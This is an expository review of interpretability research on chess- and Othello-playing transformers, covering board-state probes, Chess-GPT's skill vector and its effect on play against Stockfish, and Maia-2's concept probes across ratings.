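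These scores might be inflated, because many squares are empty and many pieces have not moved. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) excludes empty squares and pieces in their starting places when scoring a probe on a chess network. The probe's F1 score, which penalises both missed pieces and false identifications and has a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

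A more serious reservation is that high accuracy per square still allows errors on many boards. At 99.6%, an average of about 0.26 squares per board are wrong, so as many as a quarter of boards could contain an error. A commenter on *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen's earlier post about the project, pointed out that the 99.2% accuracy reported there could mean that only half of all boards were entirely right. One misplaced bishop can hide a threat of mate, so a high average does not guarantee that the network has the decisive pieces in the right place.

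Accuracy peaked at layer 6 of the eight-layer network, while the 16-layer network did not reach a similar level until layer 12. The deeper network spread the board computation over twice as many layers rather than finishing equally early and using the extra layers to choose a move. This left four layers for anything that needs the finished board. Any lookahead in Chess-GPT must happen in those four layers or begin while the board is still incomplete. Maia-3 receives the board at the start, so the depth at which something appears in one network can't be compared directly with the other.

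Karvonen also tested whether Chess-GPT uses its internal board. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on that square without changing the game record. Karvonen then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece.

| Network | Legal on the altered board, no edit | Legal on the altered board, after the edit |
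|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% |

Without the edit, most of the illegal moves were attempts to move the missing piece. With the edit, the larger network sometimes moved another piece to the vacated square, which is illegal on the real board, and its rate of legal moves on that board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%. As a side effect, the edit made the network's representation of other pawns less distinct.

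In the eight-layer network, Karvonen's edit gave 85.5% legal moves when made in a single middle layer, compared with 7.7% in the first layer and 42.5% in the last. An edit in the first layer probably comes before the network has computed the board state, so later layers overwrite it, while by the last layer the network has mostly determined its move.

Given Chess-GPT's success, lack of data is the most likely reason for the championship network's poor tracking, although the two networks also learned different games. A network can learn the board from human games. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, confirmed this with a 12-layer network trained on 94 million Lichess games by players rated from 700 to over 3000. Their linear edits succeeded 88% of the time, measured by the probability the network gave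 to legal moves.

There is less research on how a chess network works out the board. A record such as "Nf3" gives the knight's destination but not where it came from, so the network has to identify which knight moved before it can mark its original square as empty. Mei's 2025 workshop paper, *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, proposes an algorithm by which a transformer trained on chess records computes the board.

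### Whether the network has a true model of the board

A network can predict legal moves in typical games and still fail when a game takes an unusual course. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) applies stricter tests to the two Othello networks of Li and colleagues, one trained on championship games and the other on random games. If a network tracks the board, it should predict the same next moves after any two openings that lead to the same board, and its predictions should distinguish different boards. The championship network did poorly on both tests, and its predictions differed for most pairs of openings that lead to the same board. When forced detours took the game off course, the championship network failed immediately, while the random-game network continued almost perfectly.

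The same-board test is rather strict for a network that imitates people, because the moves that led to a position are also evidence of how the players will continue. This could justify some differences in the probabilities the network gives to legal moves, but it doesn't justify predicting illegal ones.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the Othello research on a larger scale, with seven language models including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that they learn the board. In chess, Davis and colleagues found that the internal state for a given board was consistent regardless of the order of moves that led to it, so the same edit to that state works at different points in a game. A network that also infers the players' skill from their moves, as Chess-GPT does, cannot be completely consistent in this way, because its internal state must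 keep some information about how the board was reached.

### Board tracking for weak and strong players

Nobody appears to have published board-probe accuracy separately for weak and strong players. Karvonen's 99.6% covers all the test games together, but it limits how much the two groups can differ. If a tenth of the test positions came from weak players' games, and every error fell in those games, the probe would still be right on 96% of their squares, far above the 75% for an untrained network. Unless weak players are very rare in the test set, Chess-GPT must track the board well in their games too.

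A small difference in board-tracking accuracy between weak and strong players' games would be hard to interpret, because weak players get into stranger positions, which a network may track less accurately after seeing fewer like them. A cleaner test would give a network the same game record twice and change only the stated rating. Chess-GPT has no rating input, but Allie does, and Allie also has to work out the board from the moves. Researchers could train board probes on Allie and compare their accuracy at stated ratings of 800 and 2200.

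*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* (2026), a Princeton thesis, reports the closest published result. Its linear probes read most human chess concepts more accurately from Maia networks that emulate stronger players. The Maia networks receive the board directly, so this is evidence about concepts that require analyzing the position, not about board tracking.

### A skill-tagged Othello network

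There also appears to be no published Othello network that takes the players' strength as an input or learned from engines of several strengths. Such a network would be useful because an engine's search depth is known exactly, whereas nobody knows how far ahead a given human looked.

The Othello engine Edax is a natural source of training games because its strength varies with its search depth. In *OLIVAW*, Norelli and Panconesi (2021) played versions of Edax that searched 4, 6, 8 or 10 moves ahead against each other in ten-game matches. Depth 10 beat depth 8 by 8–2, depth 8 beat depth 6 by 8–2, and depth 6 beat depth 4 by 6–4. Experienced players consider even depth 4 good, so a training set would also need games at depths 1 and 2 to represent weak play.

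Existing collections of games are poorly suited to training a skill-conditioned Othello model. Yamana's *Egaroucid Free Training Data* contains 52 million Othello games between two engines, but both always play at level 11. The nearest precedent is in chess. Karvonen generated 5 million games for *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, with Stockfish at 3200 playing White against versions rated from 1300 to 3200. Since the weaker player was always Black, a network could learn to use colour as a proxy for strength. An Othello set should include every pairing of search depths, with each depth playing both colours, and each record should begin with a tag for each player's depth.

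Edax always plays the same move in the same position, so varied games require varied openings. Norelli and Panconesi started their games from a list of 10,784 balanced eight-move openings. With six depths (1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10) there are 36 pairings, so that list would yield at most about 390,000 different games, far fewer than the 20 million used to train the successful Othello-GPT. Yamana's games begin with 8 to 59 random moves, which gives much more variety. Random opening moves also wouldn't contradict the tag, because they carry no information about how deeply either engine searches. Edax starts searching deeper about 20 moves before the end, so researchers would have to switch this off or leave out the endgame.

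The set should include a second kind of weak player that searches to depth 10 but occasionally plays a random legal move. Researchers could adjust the rate of random moves until this player scored the same as the depth-2 engine. The two would then be equally strong, but the depth-2 engine would lose because it doesn't look far ahead, and the other because it sometimes plays a random move instead of the one it calculated.

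After training, researchers would feed the network identical records with different tags and compare the accuracy of its board probes. Accuracy should be similar across tags, since players of every strength need to make legal moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses an adversary that chooses legal moves to try to make a chess network predict an illegal one. Researchers could run the same test under each tag as a stricter check.

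Probes for future events would test the two accounts more directly. For example, an engine can label whether the opponent can force the capture of a corner within two, four or six moves. If the network does less computation for players who look fewer moves ahead, the six-move probe should be less accurate under the depth-2 tag than under the tag for the deep but erratic player. If only the choice of move changes, the probe should be equally accurate under both. Researchers would then have to edit the corner information to check that the network uses it.

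A drop under the depth-2 tag would show that a network can learn to look less far ahead when the simulated player does, but not that Maia or Allie does this for human beginners. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that beginners' mistakes do not resemble those of a shallow search.

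## Chess-GPT's estimate of player skill and what editing it does

Chess-GPT has no rating input, so any estimate it makes of a player's strength must come from the moves. Karvonen used linear probes to look for such an estimate, then edited it to see whether the network would play better or worse.

### Reading a player's rating from the activations

Lichess publishes both players' ratings with each game. Karvonen used them as labels for probes that predicted White's rating from the network's activations between turns 25 and 35. Earlier in the game, there are too few moves to judge a player's skill.

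At first the probe estimated the rating as a number, with an average error of 150 points. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights had an average error of 215. An untrained network's activations still contain a scrambled version of its input, so they can reflect features such as the number of captures so far. If those features correlate with rating, a probe can use them even though the network has learned nothing about chess. Only the 65-point improvement over this baseline is evidence that training taught the network to estimate skill.

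The baseline does well because the ratings vary little. Most of the games were between 1550 and 1900, so a probe that always output 1725 would be within 175 points on those games. A single game is also a noisy sample of a player's strength. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1700 scores about 24% against one rated 1900, and when the weaker player wins, their moves may well look like the stronger player's. An average error of 150 points could therefore mean that the network barely distinguishes players, or that it does about as well as a single game allows.

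Karvonen then gave the probe the easier task of separating players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. This time, training the network made a large difference. The best probe on the 16-layer network was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network of the same size. For the eight-layer network, the figures were 88.6% and 70.2%. An earlier version of the experiment, in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, used cutoffs of 1516 and 2029 and got 89% and 66%, so the exact boundaries hardly matter.

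The probe scored 90.5% without having to classify the players in between, who account for most of the games, so the figure does not show that the network can place any given player accurately. The earlier post also acknowledges that the probe might detect a feature that merely correlates with skill. For instance, strong players may follow well-known openings for longer, in which case a probe that detected the opening would do well without any estimate of skill.

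### Why the estimate peaks late

The skill probes were most accurate at the last layer, whereas the board probes peaked at layer 6 in the 8-layer model and layer 12 in the 16-layer model. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network computes the board state and a range of possible moves while separately estimating the player's skill, and that this estimate influences which move it selects only in the final layers. This is a version of the different-choice account, since the same good and bad candidate moves would be present whatever the player's strength, and the estimate would affect the choice between them.

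The late peak is fairly weak evidence for this. By the last layer, the activations largely encode the character the network is about to predict. A predicted blunder is a clue that the player is weak, so the probe may partly be detecting the predicted move rather than a skill estimate that influences it. Probes on untrained networks also became more accurate in deeper layers. Karvonen doesn't explain this increase, which cannot reflect anything the networks learned.

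The network might also form an estimate of skill without using it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* covers many chess models, some trained on random games and others on high-quality games. In most of them, the board states that probes extracted had no causal role in predicting the next token. The same could be true of skill, so the next step was to change the estimate and measure the effect on play.

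### Building the skill vector

Karvonen ran the network on 2,000 games by high-rated players and 2,000 by low-rated players, and averaged the activations at turns 25 to 35 within each group. The skill vector is the difference between the averages:

v = mean(high-skill games) − mean(low-skill games)

Like the residual stream, it is a list of 512 numbers, and each layer has its own. Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out. Every average difference between them remains, whether or not it has to do with skill. The edit then adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream, in the same way as the edits to Othello discs:

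x′ = x + αv

A positive α moves the activation towards those of strong players' games, and a negative α towards those of weak players' games.

Suppose one of the 512 numbers averages 0.8 in the strong games and 0.3 in the weak ones. The vector has 0.5 in that place, and an edit with an α of 0.1 raises the number by 0.05. Karvonen repeated the edit at several layers and at every character of the game record. The edits add up across layers because each layer passes on the whole residual stream. The best setting for raising the 16-layer network's play was an α of 0.1 at layers 11 to 15. If the vector is similar at all five layers, the total shift is about half the average difference between strong and weak games.

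Another way to get a vector is to subtract the probe's weights for detecting low skill from its weights for detecting high skill, which gives a direction from weak to strong. Karvonen reports that the vectors built from averages worked better in every test, and they did restore more strength on the hardest boards. But in the published figures, the probe's vectors weakened play more, cutting the two networks' scores to 7.9% and 3.8%, compared with 11.9% and 5.5% for the averages.

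### Results against Stockfish

The edited networks played Stockfish 16 at level 0, its weakest setting, with a limit of 100,000 positions searched per move. Chess-GPT's input can hold only about 92 turns, so Karvonen stopped games at turn 90 and gave the win to any side that was more than 100 centipawns ahead in Stockfish's evaluation. Each figure in the table is Chess-GPT's score over 5,000 games. The "random start" games began with 20 random legal moves before either side chose its own.

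| Network and start | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

In games from the normal starting position, adding the vector helped only a little, by about 23 points on the Elo formula for the deeper network and 36 for the shallower one. Karvonen published the best result among the settings tried, which tends to exaggerate small gains. Subtracting the vector lowered each network's strength by about 490 points.

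Without any edit, both networks did far worse after a random start. Luck cannot explain the drop, because random moves can give either side an advantage, which would pull results towards 50%, yet the eight-layer network fell from 49.6% to 15.7%. In these games, adding the vector multiplied the deeper network's score by 2.6 and doubled the shallower one's.

### Did the network hold back its ability?

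Karvonen's explanation is that Chess-GPT is trained to predict the moves players make. If a game opens with 20 random moves, the players are very unlikely to be strong, so a good predictor should expect more weak moves. On this account, Chess-GPT loses to Stockfish because it correctly continues a bad game, and the skill vector restores some of its strength by raising its estimate of the players' skill. To check this, Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 random-start games, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill.

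*Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen's blog post about the experiment, calls the recovery very strong evidence for this reading. It also suggests that the deeper network gained more because it has more unused ability to draw on when it is "trying" to win rather than imitating a weak player.

Part of this argument is hard to dispute, because the skill vector is the same for every position and so contains no information about where the pieces stand or which move is good. When the network finds better moves after the edit, it must compute them with its own weights. The 16-layer network can therefore play these strange positions much better than its results without the edit suggest.

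It is less clear how much ability the network left unused. The edit recovered about half of the percentage points lost to the random start, 26.5 of 52.9 for the deeper network and 15.6 of 33.9 for the shallower one. The blog post leaves open whether the other half stayed lost because unfamiliar games are harder for the network or because the edit is crude. Too small an α had no effect, and too large an α made the network output random characters.

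A better choice of α might recover more. *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)* reports that edits to a chess-playing transformer should shrink exponentially as the game record gets longer to keep the output valid. Karvonen used the same α throughout each game, so the edits may have been too weak early on or too strong near the end.

Subtracting the vector after a random start lowered the deeper network's score further, from 16.7% to 5.9%. If the network had already been predicting moves like those of the weakest players in its training data, the subtraction should have had little effect. The network's estimate of skill may be graded, with 20 random moves lowering it only partway because the moves after them are more sensible. Or the subtraction may damage the network in ways unrelated to its estimate of skill.

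### Weak play or an unusual game

The skill vector may also partly encode how ordinary a game looks. Strong players' games probably contain more familiar openings and common arrangements of pieces than weak players' games do, and averaging over 2,000 games in each group does not remove such differences. On this reading, 20 random moves push the network's activations away from those seen in training, which makes its later layers work badly, and adding the vector moves the activations back. The network would then have played poorly because its activations were unusual, rather than because it was imitating a weak player.

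The win rates fit both readings. If the vector encodes familiarity, adding it should do little in a normal game, which already looks ordinary, and a lot after a random start. Subtracting it should hurt in both cases. The probe result doesn't settle the question either, because the probe learned from the same kinds of games as the vector and could have picked up the same mixture of skill and familiarity. It classified ordinary games correctly about 90% of the time but put 99.4% of random-start games in the low-skill group, so those games must lie far toward the low-skill end of its scale. That could be because random moves are worse than any human's, or because the games are unfamiliar.

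Unfamiliar games make it harder for a transformer to track the board. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained a transformer with 37 million weights on 10 million Lichess games to output the complete state of the game after every move, including castling rights and move counters. It got the whole state right 99.96% of the time on new human games and 97.38% of the time on random games cut to the same lengths. On full-length random games, which averaged about 328 moves counting both sides, compared with 69 for human games, accuracy fell to 72.93%, partly because of errors in the counters.

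The middle figure is the most relevant to Chess-GPT, whose games had only 20 random moves. Although that figure is high, one error in tracking the board can lose a game. Walker and Lyons found that their transformer tracked 99.6% of human games without error, but only 76.6% of random games of equal length. Chess-GPT may be less robust, because it learned to track the board only to predict the next character. Even so, errors in about a quarter of games would not lower a score from 69.6% to 16.7%, so poor board tracking probably explains only part of the fall.

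A network can also track an unfamiliar board correctly and still play it badly. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million weights that consistently chose legal moves in positions very unlike its training data. In Chess960, where the pieces' starting positions are shuffled, it adapted its strategy to some extent but remained weaker than engines that search. A shuffled starting position doesn't indicate a weak player, so any trouble the network has there comes from unfamiliarity.

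The layers where the edit worked help somewhat in deciding between the readings. In the 16-layer network, the best upward edit began at layer 11, by which point the network has computed most of the board. An edit cannot affect earlier layers, so they computed the same thing on each game record with and without it. The vector is therefore unlikely to have mainly repaired faulty board tracking. The eight-layer network does not allow this check, because its edit began at layer 4, before the board probes peaked.

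In the training data, bizarre positions arise mostly in weak players' games, so the network may never have learned to separate weakness from strangeness and could represent both with a single internal feature. The difference still matters for explaining the network's weak play. If it was playing below its ability, it might already have represented the better moves without choosing them. If the strange opening disrupted its later layers, it may not have computed those moves before the edit.

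Games by real beginners would help to separate the readings. The play is weak, but the games come from the same pool as the training games, so they should be familiar to the network. A researcher could take such games at turn 20, have Chess-GPT continue them against Stockfish, and add the skill vector in half of them. If the vector raised the score as much as it did after a random start, unfamiliar positions could not be the main reason for its effect. The researcher could also compute a second vector, from beginners' games minus random-start games, which would mostly encode familiarity. If adding this vector restored as much strength as the skill vector did, there would be a much weaker case for ability that the network has but does not use.

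### Why play is easier to weaken than to strengthen

Karvonen suggests that raising Chess-GPT's estimate of player skill can improve its play only slightly in normal games. The network is already trained to predict players who are, on average, stronger than it is. The average rating in its training games is 1690, while its score of 69.6% against an opponent at about 1300 implies a rating of about 1440, although engine ratings and Lichess ratings are not strictly comparable. Raising the skill estimate shifts its predictions toward better moves, but it cannot produce moves that depend on calculations its weights do not perform.

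No such limit applies to lowering the network's playing strength. The network learned from plenty of weak players' games, and bad moves take little ability to find. A typical position has a few good moves and many poor ones, so almost any disturbance to the network will tend to make its play worse. To improve its play, an edit has to shift the prediction towards one of the few good moves in position after position.

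The upward and downward edits also differed in size. In the 16-layer network, the best upward edit used five layers and the best downward edit used 15, with the same α. In the eight-layer network, the upward edit used four layers, and the downward edit used five layers and twice the α. If the vectors are of similar size at every layer, the downward edits were roughly two and a half to three times as large, so some of the asymmetry comes from comparing a small edit with a large one. Larger upward edits presumably did no better, or Karvonen would have reported them, so the limit on improvement is probably real.

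The asymmetry nearly disappears after a random start. Adding the vector raised the 16-layer network's rating by about 230 Elo points, and subtracting it lowered the rating by about 200. The eight-layer network showed a gain of about 155 and a loss of about 280. This fits the idea of a ceiling well, since the upward edit, which is weak when the network already plays near its best, becomes strong when something has pushed it far below that level.

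Some of the loss in the downward direction may come from damage to the network. Karvonen required more than 98% of the edited networks' moves to be legal, which rules out a complete breakdown. But 99.8% of the unedited 16-layer network's moves are legal, so an edited one could attempt illegal moves almost ten times as often and still pass. At 98%, more than half of all 40-move games would include at least one illegal attempt. Beginners' mistakes online are nearly always legal because the website rejects illegal moves. Extra illegal moves would therefore be a sign that the edit had disrupted the network, rather than made it imitate a beginner faithfully.

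### Moving one player's style towards another's

Nobody appears to have repeated Karvonen's skill edits on a second network trained on game records. The closest later experiment models individual players. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) froze the weights of an enlarged Maia-style convolutional network and added 32 small weight adjustments shared by all players. For each player, they learned a style vector of 256 numbers that determines how to mix these adjustments. The largest version included style vectors for 47,864 Lichess players.

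To change strength, Omi and colleagues took 100 pairs of a weak and a strong player and moved gradually from one style vector to the other:

u = (1 − λ) u_weak + λ u_strong

At λ = 0 the network plays like the weak player, and at λ = 1 like the strong one. It played 1,000 simulated games against the strong player at each value in between. As λ increased, its win rate rose roughly linearly from a low value to about one half, which is what a player should score against a copy of itself.

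This change is smoother and more controllable than Chess-GPT's, probably because both ends of the line are players the network has already learned to imitate. Karvonen's upward edit pushed Chess-GPT towards players stronger than it can imitate. The styles experiment also changes the network's effective weights, and the activations change as a result, so it is a less direct test of how a fixed network uses different estimates of skill.

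Omi and colleagues measured how an edit changes the character of the moves, which the Chess-GPT experiment did not do. To make players try harder to keep and use both bishops, they averaged the style vectors of players who were unusually strong on this trait and subtracted the average for all players, much as Karvonen did for skill. They added the result to the vectors of 2,000 randomly chosen players and had the network choose moves in a fixed set of positions. They then scored each move on several traits using Stockfish's evaluation functions. The bishops trait rose as intended, and other traits changed modestly. The same measurement on Chess-GPT could show whether the skill vector improves its moves in general or mainly changes one habit, such as leaving pieces undefended.

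### Which computation the edit changes

Adding the skill vector could raise the win rate in several ways. It might sharpen the network's representation of threats, or let its last layers follow a line of play further. It might equally leave both unchanged and shift probability from a tempting move to a sound one. If moves are drawn at random from the policy, the vector could also help by concentrating the policy, which would produce fewer wild moves. Only the first two possibilities would support the less-computation account, and the win rate alone can't distinguish them from the others.

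Leela Chess Zero shows that a network can play better moves without new calculation. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied a form of the logit lens to Leela's network. In many puzzles, a middle layer already ranked the right move first, but the final output dropped it, usually for a safer one. When they steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Leela does not imitate weak players, and the steering was more elaborate than adding one fixed vector. But someone who saw only the results would have thought the edit improved the network's calculation, when it had mostly stopped the network from dropping a move it had already found.

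It is also uncertain how much the direction of Karvonen's vector matters. The natural control is to add a random vector of the same length, and Karvonen reports none. A random vector would be unlikely to double or nearly triple a score, so the recovery after a random start probably does depend on the direction. The drop from 69.6% to 11.9% is more doubtful, since many directions might weaken play. (Jiao and colleagues did include such a control when they steered Maia-2, and randomly chosen features hardly improved its moves.)

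Random vectors may not be a strict enough control either. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* studies how a chess transformer with 270 million weights represents absolute pins, in which a piece cannot move because it would expose its king. A linear probe detected pins well, and edits along the pin direction changed the network's estimate of who was winning. But edits of the same size along a placebo direction had a larger effect, even though the two directions were nearly at right angles. The placebo direction stood for the broader fact that a king and an enemy bishop, rook or queen are on one line. The edits also rarely changed the network's recommended move. For the skill vector, comparable placebos would be directions for the length of the game, the number of pieces left or the familiarity of the opening.

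Chess-GPT's weights and code are public, so researchers could run these checks now. They would subtract the skill vector on a fixed set of positions and test whether probes for threats and later moves became less accurate at the layers after the edit, or only the predicted moves got worse.

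## Chess concepts inside Maia-2 at different ratings

Jiao and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Maia-2, which takes the rating as an input, so it needs no skill vector. They gave the network the same positions at each of its 11 rating categories and checked whether probes for facts about the board became less accurate as the rating fell. They then intervened in two ways to test whether the network's internal state at a low rating could still support the best move.

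### Positions and concepts

Jiao and colleagues took Lichess positions that already had Stockfish evaluations and ran Maia-2 on each at every rating category, giving both players the same rating. They found 2.28 million transitional positions and kept only those where the move Maia-2 predicted at the lowest rating was a blunder. This left 1,147,280 positions, which they split into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

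Because of this selection, Maia-2 blunders in all of these positions at the lowest rating and finds the best move in all of them at the highest. The results therefore describe positions where the rating matters most, not typical ones.

To measure what the network represents, the researchers defined 172 chess concepts. Each is a yes-or-no fact that a program can determine from the current board without searching ahead.

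| Group | Number of concepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threats to the opponent's pieces | 64, one per square | The piece has more attackers than defenders |
| Threats to the mover's own pieces | 64, one per square | The same, from the other side |
| King and queen safety | 4 | The opponent attacks at least five squares next to the king |
| Forks and pins | 17 | A knight attacks two or more pieces worth more than itself |
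| Structure and captures | 23 | A player has exactly two bishops |

The pawn at f7 in the opening example counts as under threat because it has two attackers and one defender. The definition ignores the value of the pieces, so it misses some real threats. If a black pawn attacks a white knight that a pawn defends, the knight has one attacker and one defender, so the label is "no", even though Black would gain by trading a pawn for a knight.

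The concepts are still relevant to the switch from blunder to best move. In 93.6% of the positions, the low-rating prediction failed to handle at least one concept that the high-rating prediction handled correctly.

### Probe accuracy across ratings

Each of Maia-2's two attention blocks outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of eight tokens. Jiao and colleagues averaged the eight vectors and trained a separate linear probe on the result for every combination of concept, block and rating category, 3,784 in total. Each probe used up to 5,000 positions with the concept and the same number without it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The positions were the same at every rating.

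The average accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation across the 11 ratings was only 0.57 percentage points. Accuracy was also stable across ratings within each group of concepts, so the average does not hide lower accuracy on forks or pins at low ratings.

A 4% error rate could still matter if the errors fell mainly in the positions where the network blunders. Jiao and colleagues checked this by comparing probe accuracy and move accuracy on the same set of positions containing the relevant concept. Move accuracy rose steeply with rating, while probe accuracy stayed close to its maximum at every rating.

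Probes trained separately at each rating could all be accurate even if the network encoded the same fact differently for beginners and masters. An output layer that could use one encoding might then be unable to use the other. To test for this, Jiao and colleagues applied each probe, without retraining, to the network's states at all the other ratings. Accuracy fell by only about 0.4 points on average. Probes trained at the highest rating were 93.2% accurate on lowest-rating states after the first block and 92.8% after the second. Probes trained at the lowest rating were 94.7% and 94.3% accurate on highest-rating states after the same two blocks.

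The network therefore encodes these facts in much the same way at every rating. The encoding changes a little, since the error rate of the highest-rating probes rises from about 4% to 7% on the lowest-rating states. The error rate rises smoothly with the distance between the ratings.

These results suggest that Maia-2 represents facts such as threats even at low ratings, though perhaps more weakly. Accuracy might not reveal a weaker signal, because it depends on which side of a probe's boundary each state falls, not on how far away it is. If the signal for a threat were half as strong at a low rating, a probe could still classify nearly every position correctly, even if the signal were too weak to affect the choice of move. Jiao and colleagues report only accuracy, but researchers could measure the signal's strength by applying one fixed probe at every rating and comparing the gap between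 its average scores for positions with and without the threat.

Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to how much a concept matters for play. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson trained versions of Stockfish's evaluation network on data that excluded every position with a particular concept. The network lost about 22 Elo points when the excluded positions were those where only one side had two bishops, and 10 when they were those where only one side had two knights. Yet probes on the normal network detected the two concepts almost equally well. Equal probe accuracy across ratings in Maia-2 therefore cannot show that a concept influences the move equally at every rating, and the different-choice account predicts that its influence varies.

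### A bishop under attack

A probe can detect a threat at every rating while the network predicts a move that does nothing about it. In a simple example, it is White's turn and a black pawn on h6 attacks White's undefended bishop on g5, so the label for a threat on g5 is "yes". White can retreat the bishop to h4, or castle and lose it. From a level position, losing a bishop for nothing lowers White's evaluation by about 300 centipawns and cuts White's winning chances from 50% to about 25%, so castling is a blunder.

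The probe and the output layer both compute weighted sums of the 1,024 numbers in the network's final state. Call this state z at the highest rating and z + δ at the lowest, so that δ is the change due to the rating. Leaving out constant terms, the two sums at the lowest rating are

probe score = w · z + w · δ

margin for the retreat = u · z + u · δ

Here w holds the probe's weights, and u is the output layer's weights for the retreat minus its weights for castling. The margin is the retreat's logit minus castling's, so the network gives the retreat a higher probability when the margin is positive. If w · δ is close to zero, the probe's output is nearly the same at both ratings. The rating can still change the move, because u differs from w and u · δ may be large.

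As an example with invented numbers, suppose the probe score is 3 at both ratings, which means 95% confidence that the bishop is under threat. If the margin is 2 at the highest rating and u · δ is −2.6, the margin at the lowest rating is −0.6. If retreating and castling are the only moves with significant probability, the probability of the retreat falls from 88% at the highest rating to 35% at the lowest, and castling becomes the first choice.

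Jiao and colleagues show a real puzzle in which the probe's reading of a threat stays level across ratings while the probabilities of the blunder and the best move change. They also used a program to check whether each predicted move dealt with the relevant concept. For a piece under threat, the move has to relocate or defend it. At ratings below the switch, 93.7% of Maia-2's predictions failed the check. The figure is high partly because a position entered this part of the study only if the prediction at the lowest rating failed.

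Maia-2's output layer uses the same weights at every rating and does not take the rating as an input. The rating can therefore affect the move only by changing the state that reaches this layer. Under the different-choice account, this state must still differ between beginners and masters, but the difference mostly changes the preference between moves and leaves information such as the threat on g5 intact.

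### Retraining only the output layer

If the state at a low rating contains enough information to find the best move, an output layer with different weights should be able to extract it. Jiao and colleagues retrained this layer, which holds 8.2% of Maia-2's weights, and froze the rest of the network. The frozen layers compute the same states as before, so the retraining cannot change the probe results.

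Jiao and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each concept, starting from the original weights. A position qualified if the concept was present, the best move addressed it, and the move predicted for the lowest rating was a blunder that did not. Only 71 of the 172 concepts had the required 500 qualifying positions. They trained the new layers to predict the best move at all 11 ratings, then tested them on held-out positions.

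The table shows the share of test positions in which the network's first choice was the best move. The two middle columns show results from steering, a separate experiment that changes the network's activations but keeps the original output layer.

| Stated rating | Original network | Steering with random features | Steering with concept features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
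| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The lowest band combines two rating categories, below 1100 and 1100–1199. In the lower category, the original network is wrong in all of these positions, so its 14.4% comes entirely from positions where the prediction has already switched by 1100–1199. At 2000 and above, which the table omits, the original network is always right. The retrained layers almost certainly lose a little accuracy there, since they reach only 91.2% in the band below.

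Retraining the layers nearly removed the effect of the rating, cutting the accuracy gap between the lowest and highest bands from 75 points to about 8. At ratings below the original switch, blunders fell from 52.5% of predictions to 8.0%, and the average loss fell from 225 centipawns to 62. The 52.5% figure is not 100% because the network often predicts a milder mistake at ratings between those where it blunders and those where it plays the best move. After retraining, only 4.1% of predictions failed to deal with the concept.

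### Whether retraining added the missing knowledge

Jiao and colleagues argue that retraining didn't teach the network something new, because a linear layer can only reweight the numbers it receives. They also trained a second set of layers only on states from the highest rating, and these still found the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band. These layers were at most 2.9 points behind the layers trained at every rating in any band.

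This result is striking because the original layer already chooses the best move in all those highest-rating states, so the extra training could only widen the best move's margin. In the bishop example, suppose training raises the margin at the highest rating from 2 to 5, while u · δ stays at −2.6. The margin at the lowest rating is then 2.4, and the retreat has a probability of about 92%. The new layer chooses the best move in the low-rating state without any training on low-rating states, which would be unlikely if the two states had little in common.

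To test whether retraining had made the network better at chess in general, Jiao and colleagues applied each new layer to positions selected for other concepts. From the 1200–1399 band upwards, the new layers did worse on average than the original one. The researchers conclude that the recovery is specific to each concept, which fits their view that a low rating changes how the network uses particular pieces of knowledge.

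This specificity may have a less favourable explanation. In every training position for the g5 layer, one of the mover's own pieces is under threat on g5 and the best move deals with the threat. The layer could learn to favour any move by the piece on g5, whatever else is on the board, and the choice among those moves would then depend mostly on the original weights. Such a layer would do well on g5 positions and badly on others, as the new layers did.

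The researchers' selection thus supplies part of the decision that a weak player gets wrong. A strong player has to judge when a threat to a bishop matters, because sometimes a checkmate or a bigger capture elsewhere is better than saving it, but for the g5 layer the threat always matters. However, a preference for one piece probably cannot explain the whole improvement, because a bishop or knight often has several safe squares and the test accepts only the best move. The low-rating state must still contain much of the information about which of those moves is best.

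Jiao and colleagues do not report two experiments that would show how much the selection contributes. One is to retrain only each layer's constant terms, which add a fixed amount to each move's logit regardless of the position. If this recovered most of the accuracy, the layers would need little information from the state. The other is to train a single output layer on all 71 concepts together and test it on ordinary positions, where its output would have to depend on which threat needs a response.

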